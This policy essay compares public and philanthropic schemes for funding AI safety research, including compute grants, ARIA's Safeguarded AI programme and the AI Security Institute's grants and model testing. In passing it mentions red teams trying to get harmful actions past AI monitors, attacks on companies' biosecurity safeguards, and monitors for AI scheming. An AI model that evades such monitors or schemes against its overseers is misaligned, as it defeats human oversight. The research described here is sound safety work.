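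In August 2026 NSF added a $100 million programme for state and regional hubs. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NSF will begin with ten hubs and encourage them to connect to the national centres. The average of $10 million per hub would buy 200 chips at $50,000 each, including servers and cables. NSF wants the hubs to support AI-enabled discovery across the sciences and train technical staff, so safety research will have to compete with fields from astronomy to medicine.

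### Britain and India

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GPUs. The UK government is investing over £1 billion in AIRR, including £750 million for the supercomputer that will use the chips bought under the government's advance market commitment.

Start-ups can get time on these machines through Sovereign AI, a government programme that invests in British AI companies. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes awards of up to 1 million GPU-hours each. The largest award would run 114 GPUs for a year, which is about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Applicants to the latest round, now closed, had to show strategic relevance to Britain, a way to grow, technical quality and ambition, and a need for a lot of compute. "Trust & assurance" was one of six priority areas, but Sovereign AI doesn't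 say how much computing time went to it.

The requirement that applicants show how they could grow will probably steer compute towards safety products that customers want. Those are also the products most likely to attract private investors, so the grants could displace a lot of private funding. A team that builds deceptive models to study them would struggle to meet the requirement, however useful its research.

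India subsidises the price of computing time instead of awarding it for free. By late 2025 its national AI programme offered start-ups and researchers access to about 38,000 GPUs at around 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. This resembles the general subsidy in the compute-price model, but most of the users are far behind the leading developers, so they put little pressure on them to cut corners. The subsidy mainly increases total AI research in India, without specifically favouring safety.

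All of these schemes could, with little effort, track how much of their computing power goes to safety research by asking applicants to classify their projects and having reviewers check the labels. Without that information, no one can tell whether an extra $10 million for general academic computing would buy $1 million or $100,000 worth of computing for safety research.

### Sharing one large model

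Interpretability researchers often need a very large model for a short time. The National Deep Inference Fabric keeps large open models loaded on shared machines for this purpose. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer that specifies which internal values to record or change. The service runs it on the shared model and sends back the results.

This saves a lot of hardware. If twenty groups each need the 400-billion-parameter model for 5% of the time, separate copies would take at least 200 GPUs, most of them idle. The groups could in principle share a single copy on ten GPUs, though they would need a few more to avoid queues.

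The service is also easier to direct towards safety than ordinary computing time, because it gives researchers who study how models reason exactly what they need but would be of little use to those who want to train a more capable model. However, it depends on open models. Researchers can't use it to look inside a company's private model unless the company agrees, and more public compute wouldn't change that.

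### How researchers respond when their access changes

Some of the 800 NAIRR projects would have gone ahead on other machines, so the number of projects doesn't measure how much a compute scheme changes research. NSF says the pilot enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible", which is plausible but hard to check without knowing what unsuccessful applicants did.

An episode at OpenAI suggests how researchers respond when their access to compute changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

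Within days, researchers changed which models they worked on, while the total amount of computing hardly changed. This before-and-after comparison covers one week at one company, and other things may have changed at the same time. It also concerns the choice of model, which is easier to change than a research topic, and free GPU-hours won't move a researcher from biology to AI safety in a week.

A grant of compute to a company may not increase the company's safety research. If a government gives a company 1,000 GPUs for safety research, the company can use them for projects it had already planned and move its own chips to other work. University groups have fewer other uses for their chips, and usually have fewer chips, so a grant is more likely to increase the safety research they do.

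The kind of lottery that would help an agency measure displacement could also provide much better evidence of whether compute grants change the direction of research. If NAIRR used one for borderline applications, and the winners then published more safety papers or more studies of larger models than the losers, that would show that the grants had this effect.

### When computing power buys labour

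AI agents now do part of a researcher's job, so credits for models buy research labour as well as equipment. According to OpenAI's September report, agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people until June 2026, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Both figures fit Emberson's estimate for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Such growth can't last long, since twelve more doublings would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

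At 250 working days a year, this is what the same usage would cost a ten-person academic group:

| Usage per researcher | Cost per day | Cost per year for ten people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's median in mid-August | $600 | $1.5 million |
| OpenAI's median in October | $2,400 | $6 million |
| OpenAI's 90th percentile in the September report | $7,000 | $17.5 million |

The $9 million that NSF gave the National Deep Inference Fabric would pay for one such group for 18 months at October's rate. OpenAI's $1 million pledge to NAIRR would pay for two months.

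An academic group might not need to spend this much. List prices are probably well above what it costs OpenAI to run its own models, and a group could give simpler tasks to cheaper models. At a tenth of OpenAI's October rate, the bill would be $600,000 a year, the same as the cost of two full-time staff in the earlier FRO example. But very heavy users pull OpenAI's average usage per person above the median, so matching that average would cost more than $6 million.

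Money spent on agents will also buy more in a safety project with many routine experiments than in one that depends on difficult engineering. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

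Agents don't remove the need for chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, doubling experiment compute alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The exponents are illustrative and describe progress in AI software, so applying them to safety research is a further guess.

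The formula can still help a group choose between spending a grant on experiments and spending it on agents. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year on staff and $500,000 on compute for experiments, and a government offers it another $1 million. If the group spends all of that on experiments, its compute triples and progress is 1.6 times as fast as before. If it spends the money on agents, and a dollar of agent time is worth as much as a dollar of staff time, progress is only 1.25 times as fast. If agents do five times as much work per dollar as staff, progress is twice as fast, so agents are the better choice.

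Whether GPU-hours or model credits are more useful will vary between projects and may change within months, so a government should let groups exchange GPU-hours for credits. It should also review the amounts often. Credits that covered the median OpenAI researcher's usage in mid-August would have covered only about a quarter of it in October.

Credits also make safety researchers depend on the companies they study. A group that examines OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI relies on the company for both the models it studies and much of its labour, and may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. Buying credits from several companies with public money would reduce that pressure. A government could also run open models on its own supercomputers. Researchers would then have somewhat less capable models, but no company could cut off their access.

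## Agencies built on the DARPA model

In an agency built on the DARPA model, a programme manager decides which problem to attack, picks the teams and can withdraw their funding. Compute grants mostly leave researchers to choose their own projects. The American government founded DARPA in 1958 and later copied the model for intelligence (IARPA, 2007) and energy (ARPA-E, 2009). Britain's version, ARIA, has a £59 million programme on AI safety called Safeguarded AI.

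### How a programme works

A programme manager usually comes from a university or a company and stays for three to five years. The manager writes a thesis explaining what nobody can do yet, why it may now be possible, and what success would look like. At ARIA, the goal must also be something that probably won't happen without the agency, which is a rough test for displacement.

The manager then funds several teams that try different approaches, and sets milestones for each. If a team falls behind, the manager can stop its project and give the money to another. Managers who will soon leave have little career reason to keep a weak project alive. But a problem that takes ten years to solve will pass through several managers, and a new one may not believe in their predecessor's thesis.

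Suppose an agency has £20 million, and each approach to a problem costs £4 million to complete and has a 20% chance of working. If the agency funds every approach to the end, it can afford five and expects one success. Now suppose the agency can tell after spending £1 million on an approach whether it will fail, and stops funding those that will. The average cost per approach falls to £1.6 million, so the agency can try about twelve and expects about 2.5 successes.

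The gain depends on the quality of the early milestone. If that milestone also wrongly stops half of the approaches that would have worked, the agency can expect only about 1.5 successes, and it has to find fifteen approaches worth trying. As with prize conditions, good early milestones are easier to write for software security than for interpretability.

### Letting one person choose

Most research funders ask a panel of experts to choose projects. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews evidence that this puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage. One study examined ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional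 ones with the same score. The average success rate was 21.4%, so this is a relative reduction of 7–9%.

In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Another study found that medical research grants were 4–9.5% less likely to be renewed if their early results reflected more risk-taking.

These penalties are fairly small, and they don't show that a single manager would choose better. Managers have their own tastes, and nobody outvotes them. However, Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E's selection records and found that its programme directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed. This suggests that managers use their freedom to take risks that a panel would avoid.

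Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), argue that the model suits only fields with a clear mission, technology young enough to improve quickly, and some obstacle that keeps good ideas from getting money elsewhere. Solar power would have qualified more easily in 1980 than today, when many companies are willing to improve it.

Several kinds of safety research meet these conditions, including safety by design and the control of untrustworthy models. Improving the general reasoning of AI models does not, because companies already spend heavily on it. A topic that meets the conditions can stop meeting them within a year or two, which makes a programme manager's job harder.

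DARPA also has the advantage that the American military can buy what its teams invent, whereas a safety agency usually has to persuade AI companies to use its results.

### Evidence from energy and the Air Force

In a 2020 study in *Nature Energy*, Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and Anadón followed 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government programme, and other similar start-ups. ARPA-E's companies went on to produce more patents than each of the three groups, and roughly twice as many as other clean-energy start-ups.

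The companies ARPA-E funded were also more successful as businesses than the rejected applicants, judging by whether they survived, raised venture capital or were acquired. But they did no better than other clean-energy start-ups. ARPA-E may have picked stronger applicants, and the sample of 25 companies is small. The results are more encouraging about invention than about getting inventions into use.

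How narrowly an agency defines its topics also matters. Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong studied this in *Opening up Military Innovation*, using the US Air Force's grants to small companies. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. The researchers compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost.

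Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about five percentage points and made the military more likely to adopt its technology. Winning a conventional competition had neither effect, though it made the company more likely to win further grants of the same kind. Open competitions attracted younger companies with less experience of defence work, but this did not explain the whole difference.

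An agency funding AI safety research should specify the problem but leave the method open, for example by asking for "tools that help people supervise AI agents" instead of one particular design. If companies can propose anything, many will propose whatever they already hope to sell. Venture capital is a poor measure of success for safety research that nobody can sell.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

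In 1983 DARPA began a ten-year, roughly $1 billion attempt to build machine intelligence. It planned three demonstrations: a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The plan was for better chips to make faster computers possible, for those computers to run better AI software, and for that software to control the vehicle and the other machines.

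The layers did not advance together. Teams building the vehicle had to start before the new computers and software were ready, so they mostly used what they could get elsewhere. The vehicle could follow roads, but it was slow, and changes in light disrupted its vision system. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back the AI work and shifted towards high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes how successive managers changed the programme's direction and never got its parts to work together.

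The programme helped advance parallel computing, in which many processors share a task, but it did not produce machine intelligence. DARPA's freedom to stop projects limited the loss, but could not save a plan in which each part depended on several others succeeding on time.

### HACMS and DARPA's work on trustworthy AI

DARPA had much more success with a narrower goal. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), begun in 2012, tried to build vehicle software that attackers could not break into. It used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input the program might receive.

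DARPA paid a red team of experts to attack the software on an ordinary small drone, and they easily took control of it. The researchers then replaced the drone's most critical software with verified code. The red team tried again with access to the code and failed.

The programme later moved to a full-sized helicopter. One of its main components was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. The red team received control of a less important part of the helicopter's computer but could not get from there to the flight controls.

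HACMS had a milestone everyone could understand and a customer with many vehicles to protect. It did not verify all of the software, because proofs took an enormous amount of work. According to ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

DARPA has also funded research on AI models themselves. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, looked for ways to help people understand a system's decisions. GARD, which followed, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model, along with free software for testing such defences. A newer programme, AI Quantified, looks for mathematical ways to predict an AI system's capabilities. These programmes are useful precedents, but an explanation that a user finds helpful is a much less definite result than a proof that software keeps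 attackers out.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a new DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan set no budget or start date, and the recommendation itself provides no new money. Robustness and control fit the DARPA model best, because a red team can test progress every few months by attacking a model or trying to get harmful actions past a monitor. Interpretability would need longer-term funding, with milestones that test whether a method finds something researchers could not have found more easily without it.

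### Safeguarded AI's original design

ARIA's programme began with an ambitious alternative to testing AI models, which was to prove that a system would stay safe across every starting condition allowed by a mathematical model of its surroundings. The original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), points out that tests cover a limited set of questions, and that users can combine models with other software in far more ways than anyone can try.

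With an electricity grid, for example, AI models would first help engineers write a mathematical model and a safety specification, such as a maximum chance of a blackout. Other AI models would train a controller and look for a proof that it met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof. If the system could not verify that the main controller was safe, a simpler backup controller would take over. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

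A proof of this kind is only as good as the mathematical model. If the engineers forget that a heatwave can disable several power lines at once, the controller may pass and still cause a blackout. Dalrymple answered that people would audit the model, which is easier than auditing a large neural network. He also limited early applications to systems that scientists already understand fairly well.

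The thesis also had a political aim. Dalrymple thought that competing governments and companies might agree to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if this could be made safe enough to protect people against dangerous AI in less than 15 years, and if gatekept systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He put existing perceptions at about 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would change them to 13 years and 6%. These numbers come from a simplified model of how rivals behave, so they are best read as an explanation of his strategy.

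### The first grants

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: theory and software tools, machine learning, and applications. It funded the theory first.

| Part of the programme | Purpose | Funding and teams |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5 million in the first year; 22 projects |
| Social and legal questions | Deciding who sets acceptable risks, and how to govern the technology | £3.4 million; six teams |
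| First phase of applications | Finding uses, collecting data and setting benchmarks | £5.4 million; nine teams |
| Machine learning | Training AI to build models, find proofs and control systems | £18 million for one organization, later cancelled |

Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* reported in 2024 that ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards, but ARIA's own *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects. Many use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that helps researchers combine different kinds of models. By September 2026, at least seven had closed and at least eleven were still active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. A closed project may simply have reached its planned end.

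ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier programme page, gives the applications budget, which works out at £600,000 per team. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that Oxford researchers would lead two of the nine projects. ARIA later reported that another team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of the process.

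The six social and legal teams had very different subjects. ARIA funded one to study AI systems that follow the law and another to study how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risks.

The machine-learning award was almost a third of the £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June call for proposals, required the winner to be a British non-profit with strong governance and security. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders and write a 30-to-50-page proposal by 1 October.

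ARIA wanted strict security because the research could help people misuse AI as well as prevent accidents. Dalrymple had said so openly in his thesis. In terms of the three leaks, part of the £18 million would have funded capability research, and ARIA planned to limit the harm by keeping that research secret.

The schedule had some of the weakness of the Strategic Computing Initiative, because a delay in one part could have left little time for the next. The theorists were to finish their specification in September 2026, programmers were to complete software based on it by August or September 2027, and the applications teams were to deliver working products by the end of that year. Early versions of the software would have reduced this risk but not removed it.

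### Dropping the £18 million award

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop.

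As the application deadline approached, Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants. He had not considered cancelling the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools.

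This is how the DARPA model is supposed to work. The person who wrote the plan admitted that an important part of it was no longer worth the money, and needed only a couple of conversations to stop it. If ARIA had signed the grant first, it would have faced a new organization with its own premises, and with staff and outside donors who had reasons to continue.

By the time ARIA cancelled the competition, it had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and others could apply without that support. Some teams had presumably persuaded donors to promise money. If an agency cancels competitions often, good teams will become less willing to enter them.

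The less flattering reading is that ARIA's plan failed the agency's own test, which is to fund things that probably won't happen without it. Private companies overtook this part of the plan within 21 months of the original thesis. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked applicants to predict how much general AI progress would improve their results by itself, a sensible question that it could have asked before designing the award.

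ARIA also avoided the loss partly because it was slow. Nearly two years would have passed between the thesis and the start of the grant. A faster agency might have spent several million pounds on abilities that commercial models were about to gain. Stopping projects quickly helps most when an agency also starts them quickly, because otherwise it may spend years preparing for conditions that have since changed.

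Dalrymple's forecast about proofs looks right, given how many computer-checked proofs AI models now produce. But the cancelled research had other goals, including training controllers that are easy to verify. Companies have less reason to do this, since most of their customers want a capable model and don't ask for a proof. So ARIA may have stopped some neglected research along with the research that companies would do anyway. A smaller award for the neglected part would have been worth considering.

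### The move to cybersecurity

In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and telecommunications, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page. It let the nine existing projects finish and considered extending a few. ARIA cancelled the second phase partly because the original plan had assumed that dangerous, highly capable AI might not become openly available, which the agency no longer believed.

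Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. This was much less disruptive than bringing in a new manager with no attachment to the project would have been. ARIA also got a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the new direction, which is that international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society harder to harm. AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it, and Ammann wants AI to help produce proofs that the software is correct.

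The new tools would store a program, its specification and its proof together. The system would accept an agent's change to the program only with a valid proof. Many agents could work at once, and people would concentrate on auditing the specification, because the computer can check the proof but not whether the specification matches what people want.

ARIA's first large test is a £20 million cybersecurity competition. The agency plans to fund three to six teams to build verified software, at £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team, at £2–3 million. Possible targets include the systems that protect infrastructure networks and the software that runs AI models.

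Projects run in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the team reviews the results and chooses its next target. This schedule is a sensible response to what happened to the £18 million award, because a team can choose a harder task within two months if a new model suddenly makes the current one easy.

The budgets also show how much the programme relies on AI. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over eight cycles that is up to £1.6 million, about half of the award. At the rate of the original seL4 project, three people working for 15 months would verify fewer than 1,300 lines of code. The teams need AI to make verification many times faster if they are to protect anything large.

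Some evidence suggests that this is possible. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three programming languages for verified software. Ordinary AI models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the easiest language, 44% in the second and 27% in the hardest. Models have improved a great deal since, but benchmark tasks come with a finished specification, and writing one is much of the work in real software.

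ARIA accepts that a specification can be incomplete and that attackers may use methods the proof does not cover. A verified program won't stop an employee from giving away a password. The agency estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and values a robust defence against them at a trillion pounds a year or more. Achieving that value would require verified software to replace a large part of the world's computer systems. A few successful components would be worth far less, though one that many organizations adopted could easily repay £20 million.

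The new focus has drawbacks as a way of steering AI research towards safety. Security software has paying customers, so companies may fund more of this work themselves than they would have of the gatekeeper research. The software also protects society from AI-assisted attacks but does not show whether an AI model is aligned. However, the results are much easier to check, and defenders can use them even if AI companies take no interest in the programme.

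Some of the work will also make AI more capable. ARIA plans to release its tools for free, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. He thinks both sides would benefit, because better models would make the tools more useful, and a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. But a model trained this way may also get better at tasks unrelated to safety.

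### Results by late 2026

ARIA had planned to start the first cybersecurity projects on 1 September 2026. In mid-November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page, still said that ARIA would announce the winners in the coming months. Applications for further teams had become open-ended, with quarterly reviews, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October as the latest cut-off.

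So far the programme has produced mathematical theory, early tools and studies of possible applications. ARIA has not yet announced that any verified system from the cybersecurity competition has survived the red team and gone into everyday use. The programme ends in December 2027, so a team that starts in January of that year will have time for five or six cycles instead of eight.

Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027 and who will maintain the tools after the programme closes. FROs also have this maintenance problem. ARIA could decide who will maintain the tools before it spends the rest of the money.

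## State AI institutes and the grants they run with companies

ARIA pays outside teams to do its research. A state AI institute also makes grants, but it employs its own researchers and tests companies' models, sometimes before release. Testing lets it steer research in ways most funders can't. It also brings the institute close to AI companies and ministers, and either group could influence which research it supports.

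### Tests, access and published agendas

*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs over a hundred technical experts. AISI can therefore start work on a topic without waiting for grant applications. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, explains that the type of work depends on how far a risk has developed. For example, companies already have safeguards meant to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons, so AISI tries to break those safeguards. A company that learns its safeguards have failed has a specific problem to fix, so testing can redirect the company's own researchers at little public cost.

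When AISI began to study AI control, no developer had any defences to attack, so one group of researchers simulated defences and another tried to get past them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review what their models do. Delaney, Guest and Williams found no company papers on control in the period up to July 2024, so AISI was working on a neglected problem. It is unclear how much AISI influenced the two companies, because their agents were becoming more capable, which gave them their own reasons to build monitors.

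Early access to models helps AISI choose its topics. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings, a minister says that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. University groups usually can't study a new model's risks until its public release. But companies give early access voluntarily, and Irving thinks some research is still easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models.

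AISI can report a fault but has no power to stop a release. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Her complaint is mainly about the law, but it also shows why a government shouldn't count on research alone to change what companies do.

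Published findings can influence other funders. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A funder of cyber defences can use this gap to estimate roughly how long it has before anyone can download a model with a dangerous new ability.

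The AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes lists of problems it wants researchers to solve. *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems that try to do dangerous things from succeeding, and how to design systems that don't try. Such a list costs little to publish and can reach people who would not otherwise have thought of working on safety. Since scientists prefer topics close to their earlier work, AISI will probably attract more economists or mathematicians if it describes its problems in their terms.

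### Britain's spending on the institute

The government's June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That matches the £60 million a year that DSIT planned for the four years from 2026/27. The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October 2026 raises the total by half. If AISI spreads the money evenly over the same four years, it will have £90 million a year. HM Treasury wants the money to pay for tests of new AI systems, research and technical standards, but did not say how much should go to each or how much AISI should pass on to outside researchers.

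Keeping senior staff may be as hard as paying for them. Irving has left to become cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligent AI, according to an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. *Sequent*, the founding post, which takes its title from the non-profit's original name, proposes to explore many approaches in parallel within one organisation. AISI has lost a leading researcher, but he still works on AI safety, and he says his time at the institute changed his mind about how much useful research people can do outside AI companies.

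### The first grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) funded 20 projects in its first grant scheme, on the risks AI creates for systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. In March 2025 it opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI's *Grants* says that proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding." This is a sensible attempt to limit displacement, although every applicant has a reason to claim their project qualifies.

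The Challenge Fund normally pays each month for work already done, once the researchers have reported on their milestones. As with X-Labs, this could leave a small non-profit short of cash, though AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first projects. The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

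About 7% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted received grants. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly £18 million more. Some of those projects may not have merited funding, but AISI could still track them to estimate the programme's displacement.

The funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies and investors, and four large technology companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that AISI added in February.

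AISI gives three examples of what the money supports:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero is building a system that keeps track of where its information came from and how far to trust it. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- **The economics of incentives.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how to set rules for AI systems whose behaviour adapts to their users. One question is what a system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that designers of rules for people don't have.
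- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. This might help developers steer a model away from misaligned solutions.

The economics project shows how a public programme can bring expertise into the field without hiring it away from another safety group, since Bergemann and Morris are prominent economists. The Stanford project carries more risk of helping capability research, because its researchers will also check whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance.

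It is too early to judge the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the grants in February 2026, and most academic projects take longer than ten months to produce much. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the programme's aims, funders and grant sizes, but no findings yet.

The second round of grants has not happened. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented the first grants as part of a growing programme, and AISI said applications would reopen in the summer. AISI later closed applications and wrote, without explaining why, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

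Cancelling the round could do lasting damage. Like many of the medical researchers in Myers's study, an economist who has spent a year learning about alignment will probably return to their old subject if there is nothing to apply for next. AISI would be more likely to keep such people if it promised two or three rounds from the start, even if each were smaller.

### The American and Canadian institutes

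The Biden administration set up the American centre in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has recently gone by CAISSI.

When the centre was first renamed, its mandate was also narrowed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to work with companies on voluntary standards, assess foreign AI systems, and concentrate on risks it could demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones.

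Its budget has been small, with Congress allowing up to $10 million to establish it in the 2024 fiscal year, about a ninth of what AISI had for 2025/26. It has had no grant programme on the scale of the Alignment Project. Instead, it brought together a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits to help write guidelines. This can still influence research, because many companies follow NIST's standards, and a standard way to measure a risk gives researchers something to improve. But a professor who wants to study an unfashionable problem for three years still needs funding for a salary.

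Canada's institute, also called CAISI, opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It leaves part of the research to CIFAR, a charity that funds scientists, which gives politicians less direct influence over the choice of projects. Canada has also joined the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers won funding through it, including Amii's Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang.

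Canada's arrangement with Britain works well for a country with a small budget. Canada benefits from a review process that drew over 800 applications, without having to run one itself. In return, it largely accepts Britain's choice of topics and depends on Britain to decide whether to hold another round.

### Company money in public programmes

OpenAI has said that its contribution will not influence which projects the Alignment Project chooses, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is believable because AISI runs the selection and, at the average grant size, OpenAI's money pays for only about 12 of the 60 projects. But a company can have influence without choosing projects. Officials who hope for another £5.6 million next year may avoid topics that would annoy the company, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

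By the government's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to two thirds of the resources for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government, £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, access to models and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The lab will therefore have to pay its staff from public money and the philanthropic donations that the government hopes to attract.

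The credits will probably affect how the lab works more than what it concludes. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a particular answer. But scientists who can use the companies' models for free will build their tools around them. When the credits run out, the lab may have to choose between paying full price and rebuilding those tools.

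A study of how much these companies' models help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be much more sensitive. The lab's remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse, but AISI is better placed to do that study because taxpayers provide its core budget. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government could help by appointing some members who have no ties to AI companies.

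Industry has more control over the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started the fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. It now belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 groups that together received more than $5 million. The Alignment Project is about seven times as large.

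The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, such as realistic fake images. Most of these topics concern what other people might do with a company's models. But one grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals, so industry money sometimes funds work that could produce very embarrassing results for a member company.

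### Does company funding change what academics study?

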